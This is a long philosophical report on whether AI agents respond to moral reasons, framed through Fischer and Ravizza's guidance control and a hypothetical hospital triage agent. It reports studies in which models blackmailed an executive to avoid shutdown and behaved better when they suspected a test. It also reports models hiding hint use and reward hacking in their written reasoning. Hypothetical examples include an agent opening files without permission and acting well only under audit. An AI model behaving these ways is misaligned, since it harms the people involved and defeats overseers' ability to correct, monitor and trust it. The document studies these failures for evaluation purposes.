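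Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, where people would waver too. All four models also date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and later models may be more consistent.

It can be hard to tell which edits are irrelevant. Adding "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" led the models to blame the narrator more. van Nuenen and Sachdeva class this as a persuasion cue, but a history of overreacting is arguably evidence about who was at fault this time. If so, a model that changed its verdict was being receptive. Adding that everyone the narrator talked to took her side is weaker evidence, though not obviously worthless.

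Even perfectly stable behaviour may not show that a model recognises moral reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports tests of AI agents in a published scenario about insider trading. Four models sometimes broke the rules, and how often they did so depended heavily on morally irrelevant changes in wording. Qwen3 235B was among the less affected, but its rate still varied by 48.7 percentage points. The tests measure choices, which also depend on whether an agent acts on the reasons it recognises. Other models never broke the rules under any wording. They may have a robust grasp of what is wrong with insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise this particular test. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because every rewording kept the scenario's structure. Researchers would need a new situation in which trading is wrong for the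 same reason but nothing else resembles the published test.

### Blind spots in trained systems

Like Tony in Todd and Tognazzini's example, an agent could do well on all of these tests and still have been unable to recognise the one reason it acted against. Machines often have such gaps, which are strange in people.

MedEthEx, a 2006 program that Semler discusses, is a clear example. Its developers trained it on a medical ethicist's judgements to weigh three duties: to respect a patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. For each possible action, someone enters an estimate of how strongly each duty is involved. The program's pattern of responses to these duties could be perfectly orderly. But if the only thing wrong with a treatment plan were that the patient had bribed her way up the waiting list, the program could not recognise this sufficient reason against the plan, because it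 has no input for unfairness.

The developers of MedEthEx chose its limits and could list them. Nobody chooses a language model's blind spots, which may depend on how someone tells a story rather than on what the story is about. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, the verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas stayed the same under the trivial edits but changed with the point of view. Engineers who tried only trivial edits would have counted those verdicts as stable.

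Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs to Fischer and Ravizza's account. One is to treat receptivity as the account treats reactivity, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise any. They find this implausible even for people, and MedEthEx shows that it is false for machines.

A more modest repair is to claim that the ability to recognise reasons is uniform within each type of reason. If your friend sees that breaking a promise to Jim was wrong but claims he can't see the problem with breaking one to Jill, you could reasonably suspect him of being obstinate, because you know a good deal about how people understand promises. We have no such background knowledge about a trained network. Its internal states need not group cases as we do, and it might handle promises between friends well but miss the same promise in the middle of a contract. Uniformity within a type therefore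 has to be tested for each system. Even if a system passes, it can still fail to recognise a whole type of reason, as MedEthEx fails to recognise unfairness.

The preferred revision requires receptivity to the actual reason, which means that in at least one possible scenario the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. A model can therefore be receptive enough for responsibility in one case but not in the next, even with the same weights and an excellent average score.

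For a language model, however, this requirement is too easy to satisfy. Sampling gives almost every possible sentence some probability, however small. If the engineers rerun the file often enough, the agent will eventually write that the patient's danger is a reason to see her sooner, and it might write the same about a patient in no danger. A single success is therefore evidence of recognition only if the agent mentions danger more often when the patient is in danger.

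The engineers could also give the reason away by accident. If they add the sentence "Remember that a risk of permanent harm is a reason to see someone sooner" and the agent then agrees, they have done the recognising for it. Snoswell and colleagues find the same fault with tidy test cases. In a fair test, the engineers could change the wording, layout and order of the facts, and perhaps give the agent longer to work, but they could not name the reason. It isn't always clear which changes are fair. For example, stating that the harm is blindness adds a fact that the original note may have left vague, and that vagueness might be a good excuse for missing it.

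The hospital's agent overlooked a 20% risk of permanent harm in one file. Suppose the engineers rewrite the note in 50 ways that all keep the risk but never say what follows from it. The agent recognises the danger in 12 of them, and claims to see a danger in one of 50 matching notes without the risk. The difference is too large to be chance, so the agent was able to recognise the reason it overlooked, and Tony's excuse doesn't apply to it. Todd and Tognazzini's definition sets no minimum rate of recognition. Someone who agrees with Coates and Swenson that responsibility comes in degrees could add that this agent is less responsible for its oversight than one that recognises the danger in 45 of the 50 notes.

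## Whether a policy acts on the moral reasons it recognises

The hospital's agent recorded a patient's 50% risk of permanent harm as a reason to see her sooner, but it kept her waiting. It would have moved her up the queue only if harm had been certain. Whether the agent has an excuse depends on whether it could have acted on the reason it recognised.

Fischer and Ravizza would say that it could, because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece" and the agent did react to certain harm. As Todd and Tognazzini point out, this means an agent can't recognise a reason and be unable to act on that one alone. It can still fail to recognise a particular reason, as Tony does.

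### The man who would leave only for a fire

The philosopher Alfred Mele objects to the test for weak reactivity with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. His family have repeatedly tried persuasion and incentives, but he misses even his daughter's wedding. Fred passes the test because he is more afraid of fire than of leaving the house, and if the house had been burning that day he would have left it and gone on to the wedding. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, because he isn't responsible for having the phobia and only something as frightening as a fire would get him out. The problem is general, since we can usually imagine some reason that would have moved even someone with an extreme phobia or addiction.

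Fischer and Ravizza accept that their account makes Fred responsible, and they defend this by distinguishing him from people who have no control over what they do, such as someone with a truly irresistible urge or someone whose brain another person is manipulating like a marionette. Fred's urge is strong, but he can resist it. They also separate responsibility from blame. People can be responsible for morally neutral acts, and even if someone is a fitting target for resentment, it may be wrong, all things considered, to resent him. Fischer and Ravizza would not blame Fred for missing the wedding, and they add that the drastic incentive he needs could help to shape a theory of blameworthiness.

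So they agree with Mele about how to treat Fred, but not about what he was able to do. In a footnote they apply the "all of a piece" claim to him and conclude that his mechanism could have responded even to his actual reason for going out, the wedding. That is hard to believe, because ten years of attempts to persuade him look like a long series of trials, and he stayed at home in every one. The imagined fire shows that he isn't paralysed, but it is poor evidence that he could have gone out for a wedding.

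Later, in 2006, Fischer was open to Mele's suggestion of strengthening the reactivity condition so that people like Fred fail it. He pictured "spheres of responsiveness", with the outer spheres containing reactions too remote to establish responsibility. He admitted the borders might be hard to draw and did not try to draw them. He thought the change was consistent with the original claim, because an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular context.

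This keeps the claim but makes it much less useful, because if great difficulty can excuse an agent, knowing that the agent has a general power to react doesn't tell us whether it has an excuse. We would have to see how it reacts to reasons close to the one it faced. The philosopher Michael McKenna also suggests a stronger reactivity condition, though still weaker than the one for receptivity. He credits Mele with pointing out that it would be very hard to say how much weaker.

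### Other reasons and the actual reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out a further challenge from McKenna. Suppose determinism is true and someone does something she knows is wrong. In the nearest scenario in which she has that same reason to refrain, she still does it. The evidence that she can react to reasons therefore comes entirely from her reactions to other reasons, yet we blame her for ignoring this one. The entry calls this ironic and leaves open whether it is a good objection.

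The same thing happens with the hospital's agent. With random sampling turned off, the agent makes the patient wait every time the engineers rerun the 50% file. They can see signs of reactivity only by running a file with a different risk.

Fischer and Ravizza need the "all of a piece" claim to draw a conclusion about the original file from that one. McKenna asks why the agent couldn't have the narrower power to react only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza had considered a similar case in another version of the story about Brown and the drug Plezu, in which he resists only when a strong reason gives him considerably more energy or focus. In their view, the strong reason brings a different mechanism into play, so his success doesn't show that his usual mechanism reacts only to strong reasons. McKenna finds no basis for this. It is simpler to say that Brown has one mechanism, which reacts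 only to strong reasons.

Their answer also fits badly with what they say about Fred. If extra energy gives Brown a new mechanism, a raging fire presumably gives Fred one too. In that case the fire doesn't show that Fred's usual mechanism is reactive. They could then agree with Mele that Fred isn't responsible, but they would have to withdraw their reply to him.

With a machine, a fact about how it is built can sometimes settle whether the mechanism changed between two cases. Suppose the hospital's scaffold sends a note to a second, more expensive model whenever the note describes harm as certain. The second model would then have produced the agent's one success, at 100%, and that success would not be evidence of what the first model could do at 50%. If the same model handled both files in the same way, Fischer and Ravizza would need some other ground for claiming that the mechanism had changed.

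Ishtiyaque Haji, who defends a similar theory, is more specific about what to hold fixed. He includes the desire that led to the action, the motives that gave that desire its strength, and the agent's scheme of values. With these fixed, a severe addict would resist taking a drug only because of something like the fear of immediate death, which is too little reactivity for the addict to count as acting freely. The encyclopedia entry suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could adopt this as a friendly amendment.

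Haji also suggests testing reactivity to the same reason by changing the agent's background beliefs. McKenna says his own proposal is very similar. The engineers could do this by keeping the 50% risk in the file and adding, for instance, that staff have approved changes to the queue before. They would make the same addition to a file with no risk, to check whether it leads the agent to reorder every queue. If the agent moves only the patient in danger, it can act on the same reason it ignored before.

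This is a better test than Fischer and Ravizza's because it needs no assumption about how one reaction bears on another, and it matches Todd and Tognazzini's requirement that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason. It is also easy to run on software.

### Why good conduct may not carry over

The "all of a piece" claim has some appeal when applied to people. Keeping a promise and resisting a third drink both seem to draw on a general ability to do what one has decided to do, and someone who does either has at least shown that they have that ability. But Todd and Tognazzini list Derk Pereboom, McKenna and Gary Watson among the claim's critics, and note that Fischer himself came to think his theory could do without it.

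There is less reason to believe the claim about a trained network. Training adjusts the weights to suit the situations it covers, and it need not produce a single route from recognising a reason to acting on it. A language model might learn to give sound moral advice when a user asks for it, and also learn to issue the commands that complete a task when a scaffold gives it tools. These could be largely separate habits.

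Suppose the engineers collect 200 files in which the agent's notes record a patient's danger as a sufficient reason to see her sooner. In half of them, the standing instructions don't mention speed, and the agent moves 90 of the 100 patients to earlier appointments. In the other half, the instructions set a target for appointments filled per hour, and the agent moves 2. With a target, it also moves 2 out of 100 patients who are not in danger, so danger seems to make no difference then.

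The figures suggest that the agent can act on danger in one kind of situation and not in the other. If reactivity is all of a piece, such a local gap is impossible, and the 90 successes show that the agent could also have moved the 98 patients it left waiting under the target.

A defender could reply that the target is only a temptation. Fischer went to a basketball game when he knew he should be working, and nobody concludes that he was unable to stay at home. The agent's original 98 failures are consistent with either a temptation or an irresistible urge. To tell which it is, the engineers could keep the target and raise the risk. If the agent moves 40 of 100 patients at a risk of 90%, it resembles someone who gives in to temptation, or perhaps just someone with bad priorities. If it moves no more patients than before, however high the risk and however the engineers word the file, the target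 works more like an irresistible urge.

Researchers must also measure reactivity only in cases where the agent has recognised the reason. Suppose two agents each move 30 out of 100 patients who ought to be moved. One recognises the danger to 32 patients and moves 30 of them (94%). The other recognises the danger to 95 and moves 30 (32%). The first agent's main problem is failing to recognise the danger, while the second usually recognises it but doesn't act. Both would get the same score if it were based on conduct alone. The insider-trading tests in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* produced scores of this kind.

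### Penalties and moral reasons

The reason an agent reacts to need not be a moral one, and the "all of a piece" claim is also supposed to make this harmless. Without the claim, an agent that recognises moral reasons but is moved only by threats could pass the test.

Rewards in training alter a system's weights whether or not the system represents those rewards. If the prompt mentions a penalty, however, the system can take it into account when it acts.

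The engineers can distinguish a reaction to such a penalty from a reaction to a moral reason by varying the patient's danger and the prospect of an audit independently. These invented figures show how many of 100 patients each of two agents moves in each condition.

| | Danger, audit | Danger, no audit | No danger, audit | No danger, no audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 90 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
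| Second agent | 88 | 84 | 10 | 9 |

The first agent reacts to danger almost only when someone will check, while the second reacts whether or not anyone will. If the engineers had tested only the audited files, they would have thought the two agents equally good.

Fischer and Ravizza would say that the first agent could also have moved the patients when there was no audit. With a person we would probably agree. A shop assistant who steals only when the camera is off knows that stealing is wrong, and we assume that he could also restrain himself when it is off. We base that assumption on long experience with people, and we have much less experience with networks. It would be safer to vary the rest of the file, as Haji suggests, and look for unaudited cases in which the first agent does act on danger.

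The table also doesn't prove that the first agent acts from fear of a penalty. The agent also learns from the audit announcement that the hospital cares about patients' safety, and it may be doing what it thinks the hospital wants. The engineers could test this by announcing an audit that will check only spelling. If the agent still moves patients who are in danger, it seems to be responding to being watched.

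### Models that object and then act

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model reads in company email that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

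Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead with it. If that reasoning reflects what the models recognised, which is a separate question, they recognised a moral reason and acted against it. This doesn't show that they were unable to act on it. Weak-willed people also do what they know to be wrong, and the test for reasons-responsiveness was designed so that this would not excuse them.

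When the researchers added explicit instructions against such behaviour, the rates fell, though not to zero, which is some evidence that the models' conduct could change. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, a model that held back because of an instruction could equally have held back because of the harm to the executive. But developers train these models to obey prohibitions, and a model might be good at that and bad at acting on a moral objection it has raised itself. To test whether a model can act on its own objections, researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and change other details of the story.

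Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This resembles the case of the shop assistant and the camera. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, though, so whatever made the model suspicious in some runs may also have made it behave better.

The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. It gave the models few options and put the compromising information right next to the threat. A model trained on many thrillers might treat the scenario as a story and write the next scene, including the line about blackmail being wrong. In that case the run would be weak evidence about both recognition and reaction. The models are also more than a year old, so their rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

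A more direct comparison would use the same emails in two sets of runs. Researchers would ask the model whether blackmail is permissible in this situation in one set and let it act in the other. A mismatch between its judgement and its action would not necessarily show that it fails to act on reasons it recognises, since the question draws attention to blackmail and the task does not. A third set of runs, in which the model must list the considerations for and against each option before acting, would show whether the mismatch disappears when the model is aware of the objection.

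### What a failure shows

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to complete a patient's record, and the agent opens another clinic's files without permission. This conduct is consistent with three different diagnoses.

The agent may not have recognised that it lacked permission. This excuses it only if its mechanism is not regularly receptive to reasons or, under a condition Todd and Tognazzini add, if the agent could not have recognised this particular limit.

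Or it may have recognised the limit and been unable to act on it. One bad run can't establish this, and neither can a hundred identical ones when sampling is off. The engineers would have to change the circumstances and the stakes and find that the agent goes into the other clinic's files regardless. Even then they would have tried only some of the possible scenarios, so their confidence should depend on how varied those were. (If the scaffold ignores the agent's request to stop, the agent chose correctly and the fault lies further down the line.)

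Finally, the agent may have recognised the limit, been able to respect it and gone ahead anyway. Such an agent meets the responsiveness condition. If the mechanism is also its own, it is a candidate for blame, though only a candidate, as Fred's case shows. An agent that would have stopped if someone had mentioned a patient's objection seems more blameworthy than one that would have stopped only if the intrusion were about to kill someone.

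Engineers who want to tell the second diagnosis from the third should start with small changes. For example, they might remove the deadline but leave the files and the lack of permission unchanged. If the agent now stops to ask for access, but doesn't when it already has permission, it was able to act on the limit it ignored. If it stops only when they also threaten to switch it off, Fischer and Ravizza would still conclude that it was able to act on the limit, but for a trained network that conclusion needs independent support.

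## Acting for a reason and acting in line with it

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He may do this only because a good reputation brings in customers. If so, he acts in line with a moral reason but not for it. A second shopkeeper, who charges the same prices because he thinks it would be wrong to cheat a child, does act for that reason, although on an ordinary day the two men do exactly the same thing.

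The first shopkeeper would probably overcharge a tourist who will never come back, which would reveal his motive, much as the unaudited files revealed that the agent moved patients only when somebody would check. But the two shopkeepers differ in why they charge the child a fair price today, even if no such tourist ever arrives. The tourist would only help us discover that difference.

Guidance control requires the process that responds to reasons to produce the action. If the second shopkeeper thinks about fairness while a locked till sets the price, his thinking responds to reasons but doesn't control what the child pays. Guidance control does not require acting for a moral reason. If it did, nobody would control their own wrongdoing, and a man who overcharges a tourist plainly controls what he does. The distinction between acting for a reason and acting in line with it also affects which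 test results count, so it mattered whether danger led the hospital's agent to move the patient in the 100% file.

Praise requires more than guidance control. The first shopkeeper has guidance control over his prices, but we can't credit him with concern for the child, because the child's interests are not among his reasons for charging what he does.

### Accidental fit

In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) asks how a reason and an action must be related for the action to be a response to the reason. It can't be a fluke that the agent did what there was reason to do. He thinks most philosophers take this to mean that the reason and the action must go together across some range of alternative circumstances. He calls this view modalism and finds it elsewhere too, for example in theories on which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

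Let p be the fact that there is a reason to do something, and q the fact that the agent does it. On his own proposal, p and q are connected non-accidentally if one explanation covers both and cannot be split into separate explanations of p and q. Suppose two colleagues turn up at the same café at noon. If one came for lunch and the other to get out of the rain, their meeting is a coincidence, because each arrival has its own explanation. If they arranged to meet, the arrangement explains both arrivals.

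The first shopkeeper's honesty is like the meeting in the rain. He ought to charge the child a fair price because cheating her would wrong her, but he charges it because fairness pays. In a small town where everyone hears about everything, fairness might pay every time, which would make the match between what he ought to do and what he does very secure. Unlike Heering, a modalist has to widen the range of circumstances until it includes the friendless tourist, and then say why that case is relevant and others aren't.

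A single explanation is not enough, though. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a broken thermometer whose readings wander at random while a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match them. The helper explains why the reading and the temperature agree, but the thermometer isn't responding to the temperature. Heering's account can handle this case because he also requires that the reason itself rationally explain the action, and here the reading determines the temperature rather than the other way around.

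If Heering is right, the engineers' reruns are evidence that an agent responded to a reason, but they don't constitute the response. This fits Fischer's conviction that responsibility depends on how the action actually came about. It also means that an agent could respond to danger in one file even if something would have interfered with its response in every similar file.

The proposal is harder to apply to a trained network than to a shopkeeper. Developers may have rewarded an agent for moving patients in danger because danger matters, but the agent could still have learned to look for the yellow forms on which nurses record urgent cases. Citing its training to explain both why it ought to move a particular patient and why it does therefore wouldn't show that it is responding to her danger. The explanation has to include her danger and the agent's own treatment of it as a reason to move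 her. A complete list of the network's multiplications would explain the output without showing whether the agent treated her danger that way. Someone has to show that a description in terms of reasons fits the calculation, and Heering's definition doesn't include a method for doing so.

### The soldier who doesn't care

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons at all. They wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains, they thought that existing objections tended to be contingent, such as the worry that a weapon would fail to meet the laws of war. So they suppose that a future weapon makes decisions as good as a human soldier's, and argue as follows:

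1. Anyone deciding matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason involves taking some consideration as a reason, which requires something like a belief about it, or at least holding it before one's mind.
3. An autonomous weapon can do neither.
4. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting it decide whom to kill, however well it chooses.

The first premise comes from just war theory, which traditionally requires a state to go to war with the right intention. Purves and his co-authors extend the requirement to each soldier's conduct during the war. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) points out that this extension isn't part of the traditional theory, although it has defenders.

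They support it with the case of a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He joins the army on the just side, spares civilians, never uses more force than the rules allow, and kills a great many enemy soldiers. They say that if sending him troubles us, sending a machine should too. They don't claim that the objection is decisive. A weapon that made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers might still be the better choice.

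Some critics attack the use of the argument rather than its account of machines. Dombrovszki replies that driverless cars will sometimes make life-and-death decisions too, so the argument also counts against a technology that most people welcome. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares the weapons with actual soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, and some of whom act from hatred. It argues that sending a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is better than sending a person who might. Both replies could succeed even if no machine ever acts for a reason, and the second assumes that the weapon has no reasons, so neither helps with guidance control.

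The third premise is the important one for guidance control. If machines can't take anything as a reason, they can't be receptive to reasons or act on them, so they fail Fischer and Ravizza's test at the start.

Patrick Butlin denies this for model-based reinforcement learners, and Dung sets out Butlin's argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. These systems represent which states are likely to follow from each action and how valuable those states are, and use both to choose. For example, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor might represent that turning left leads to the ward and turning right leads to a locked door, and so turn left. Butlin says that such a system acts for reasons, because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on the basis of those facts.

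Dung thinks this standard is too easy to meet. The human brain makes similar calculations when it controls a reaching arm, but we can't reflect on or experience them, and we don't normally call them our reasons. He thinks a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider a reason as a reason and endorse or reject it, but he leaves open whether these capacities are necessary. He uses "beliefs" to mean structured states that carry information, combine with one another and with different motives, and change in response to new evidence. He doesn't include consciousness among these capacities, although he admits that it is an open question whether intentional action requires it.

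So even on Dung's more demanding view, whether a machine can act for reasons depends on how it works. Purves and his co-authors had weapons with narrow abilities in mind, and may well have been right about those. But their third premise is much weaker as a claim about all artificial systems, because on a functional account of belief, a machine could satisfy the second premise.

Dung's requirement of reflection is consistent with Fischer and Ravizza's account, on which someone who dodges a frisbee without thinking responds to a reason. Dung requires only the ability to reflect, and the person who dodges the frisbee has that ability.

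Another worry concerns Butlin's phrase "given their goals". Moral reasons are supposed to apply to us whatever our goals are, and a robot that avoids knocking people over because of its goals may look like the first shopkeeper. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the robot represents. That shopkeeper treats fairness as a means to profit. If the robot gives a low value to any state in which someone is hurt, and doesn't represent this as a means to anything further, then someone's being hurt counts against an action in its own right. The robot's developers may have chosen that value for profit, but profit would then be their reason and not the robot's. Whether a particular robot represents people being hurt, or only contact with its bumper, is a question about its receptivity.

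### An agent that asks someone else

Suppose the hospital replaces its agent with one that has no moral views. Whenever a file raises a moral question, the new agent sends the file to a separate service and follows its answer, either "move her" or "leave her". If the service's answers are good, the agent's conduct will be good too, and will vary with the danger to patients as it should.

Zacharus Gudmunsen considers this kind of agent in *The Moral Decision Machine* (2024), where he imagines a machine that responds to moral reasons only by deferring to others. He argues that it nevertheless responds to them as competently as people do, which makes it a counterexample to arguments that no artificial agent can do so. But he doesn't conclude that it is a responsible moral agent. There are good grounds for thinking that someone who always defers on moral questions isn't one, and he connects this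 with a lack of authenticity.

A nurse who defers to a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk is still acting on the patient's danger, because she knows what the estimate is about and why it matters. The hospital's new agent instead defers about which considerations matter and how much. It could carry out the instruction "move her" without representing that anyone was in danger.

Heering's proposal gives a mixed result here. The patient's danger explains the service's answer, and the answer explains the move, so the fit between danger and action is no coincidence. But the agent's reason for moving her is the service's answer. The engineers could test this by having the service return wrong answers for a day. If the agent follows every one of them, where a nurse would eventually object, its actions depend on the service's answers rather than on the danger.

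Gudmunsen is probably right that the agent and its source of advice can together be responsive to moral reasons. But this doesn't show that the agent alone is responsive, and the agent can't get guidance control from a responsive process that belongs to someone else. An agent that asked for advice, compared it with the file and sometimes rejected it would have a much stronger claim to guidance control.

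### Performance and competence

A language model can defer less visibly, by repeating what people have already written about a case. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in 2026, therefore separates two abilities. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, as the first shopkeeper does. Moral competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, as the second does.

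Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. On a literal reading, the first shopkeeper has this ability. The *Nature* definition is closer to what guidance control requires, because it concerns what the output is based on.

Imitation is hard to distinguish from competence because the training data contain so much moral discussion. Joshua May, one of the roadmap's co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, that a model can perform well without understanding. The training data already include the standard test questions and experts' comments on the answers. Asking a model to justify its verdict doesn't help much, because the justification may be in the training data too. Models are also good at predicting which answer the questioner would like.

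The roadmap therefore proposes new questions that work against these habits. One involves artificial insemination and unusual family relationships. Few people have written about such a case, and a model that matched it to the nearest familiar topic might condemn it as incest. The roadmap also proposes varying morally relevant and irrelevant details, much as the hospital's engineers edited patients' files, along with the wording and format of the questions. In one earlier experiment, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

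These are sensible tests, but it doesn't matter that a model learned its answer from other people, as long as the features of the present case now determine that answer. The same is true of a kind adult who learned kindness growing up. May doubts that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. A more cautious conclusion would be that the usual tests could not have shown whether current systems are morally competent.

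### Whether written reasoning names the cause

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning accurately reported what the answer was based on, researchers could simply read it to find out. Earlier examples in this report assumed that the hospital agent's notes showed its reasons. Anyone who concludes from a model's written reasoning that it recognised blackmail as unethical makes the same assumption.

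In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model each question twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system. For the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers counted how often it mentioned using the hint in its written reasoning. They also adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

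Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint involved unauthorised information, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

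The researchers inserted the hints themselves, so they could tell that the hints caused most of the switches. When a model switched its answer and then gave only a tidy argument from chemistry, its explanation usually left out the cause of the switch.

Later work is more encouraging about some kinds of reasoning. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used hints so complicated that a model had to work through them to benefit. The models almost always showed in writing that they were using the hints. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) examined how well a second model could detect such influences and other behaviour by reading the first model's reasoning. Most of the leading models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. Models often need written steps for a long calculation, but a simple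 hint can change their answer without any. All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages should not be applied to models released in 2026.

A moral reason such as "She could go blind" can be as simple as a hint. It takes no working out, so it might change a decision without appearing in the notes. The same is true of an improper reason. Suppose the engineers take 100 files of patients with a moderate risk of harm, all of whom the agent has left waiting. When they rerun the files unchanged, the agent moves 4 patients. When they add a sentence saying the patient's family has donated to the hospital, it moves 34, so about 30 of the moves are due to the donation. The agent mentions the donation in only 6 of its notes, or roughly one for every five moves due to it, and cites the risk of harm in the other 28.

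Those 28 notes could still be partly true. To find out, the engineers would keep the donation and remove the risk. If the agent now moves only 3 patients, neither consideration has much effect alone, and the agent was acting on both together, though the notes gave only one of them. If it still moves 33, the risk had no effect, and the agent resembles a shopkeeper who falsely says he keeps his prices fair for the children's sake.

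Even if the donation caused the moves, the agent might not have treated it as a reason. The added sentence might have affected the agent by making the file longer or its tone warmer. Testing a sentence of the same length and tone about the family's holiday instead would help rule that out.

People can act for reasons even if they give an incomplete account of them. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and denied that position had affected it. We don't conclude from this that shoppers never act for reasons, and a language model's failure to mention a cause isn't enough to conclude that about the model either. But such omissions do mean that we can't treat the model's notes as proof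 of which reason it acted on.

Mentioning a reason is also weak evidence that a model acted for it, because the model may repeat a striking phrase from the file without using it. Researchers can check this by changing the written reasoning and letting the model continue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Anthropic researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. How often this changed the final answer varied a great deal from task to task.

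The hospital's engineers could delete the sentence about the patient's danger from the agent's notes before it decides whether to move her. If it then leaves her waiting, the sentence helped cause the original move. If it moves her anyway, the sentence was unnecessary, but her danger may still have been the agent's reason, since the model can read about it in the file and use it in calculations it never writes down.

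## Systems built to act on explicit moral reasons

A language model's notes may leave out the reason it acted on, because the model can decide without using the notes. Some researchers avoid this problem by building agents that can't act until they have worked through an explicit list of reasons. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed such a design for reinforcement learning in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. Their agent learns its ordinary task from rewards, while a separate module works out its moral obligations and filters out actions that would violate them. Emery Neufeld and colleagues had already put a moral filter on a learning agent, but programmers fixed the filter's rules in advance. Baum and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn its reasons from criticism.

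### The bridge dilemma

Their example is a small grid world in which an agent carries a package over a narrow bridge from the north shore of a river to the south. On each turn it can move one square, stand still, or pull someone out of the water in a neighbouring square. People wander and sometimes fall in, and they drown after a while if nobody helps. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the river.

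Suppose someone is drowning to the south, and another person is standing on the bridge directly in the agent's way. The software first labels the morally relevant facts: B, there is someone on the bridge, and D, there is someone drowning. Two default rules then apply:

- B → wait
- D → rescue

A default rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it, so B and D are reasons that other reasons can defeat. The philosopher John Horty developed this logic as a model of how reasons combine.

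The module next checks whether the agent can both wait and rescue. For each obligation, it has a list of the moves that could begin to fulfil it. The list for waiting contains every move except a step south, and the list for rescuing contains only a step south. No move is on both lists, so the module adds the fact that the agent cannot do both.

The module needs a priority to settle the conflict, and here the rescue rule ranks above the waiting rule. Horty calls a rule binding if the facts trigger it, the rules the agent has accepted do not contradict it, and no triggered rule of higher priority defeats it. The agent should accept a set of rules S only if S contains exactly the rules that are binding once the agent accepts S, that is, if S = Binding(S). The set containing only the waiting rule fails this test because the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule. The set containing both rules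 fails because they contradict each other, and the empty set fails because it leaves out the rescue rule, which is binding. Only the set containing just the rescue rule passes. The filter therefore removes every move except the step south, and the agent pushes the person off the bridge.

Without a priority, the waiting rule alone would also pass, and the agent would pick one of the two sets at random. If it picked waiting, the filter would remove the step south and let the learned policy choose among the other moves.

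Baum and colleagues do not claim that rescuing is the right answer to the dilemma. They call an action justified if the reasons the agent has support it overall, so an agent with terrible rules could be justified in everything it did. They call an action justifiable if the reasons that actually exist support it.

### What the moral judge teaches

The agent starts with no moral rules and gets them from a "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or a program. When the agent violates an obligation, the judge names the obligation and the reason for it.

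Suppose the agent walks past someone in the water. The judge tells it that it should have rescued her because she was drowning, and the agent adds the rule D → rescue. Later it faces the dilemma, randomly chooses to wait, and receives the same criticism. It already has the rule, so it ranks that rule above the one it acted on. An agent that had only the waiting rule when it first faced the dilemma would learn both the rescue rule and its priority from a single criticism.

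People give this kind of criticism all the time, which is an advantage of the method, but the agent may learn more than the judge meant. A judge might criticise the agent for waiting because the person on the bridge was a strong swimmer. The feedback can't include that detail, so the agent will rank rescuing first whenever the two rules conflict, even if the next person on the bridge can't swim. If another judge then objects, the agent will have contradictory priorities. Baum and colleagues left inconsistent feedback to future research and planned to use a program as the first judge.

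### Tests in simulated worlds

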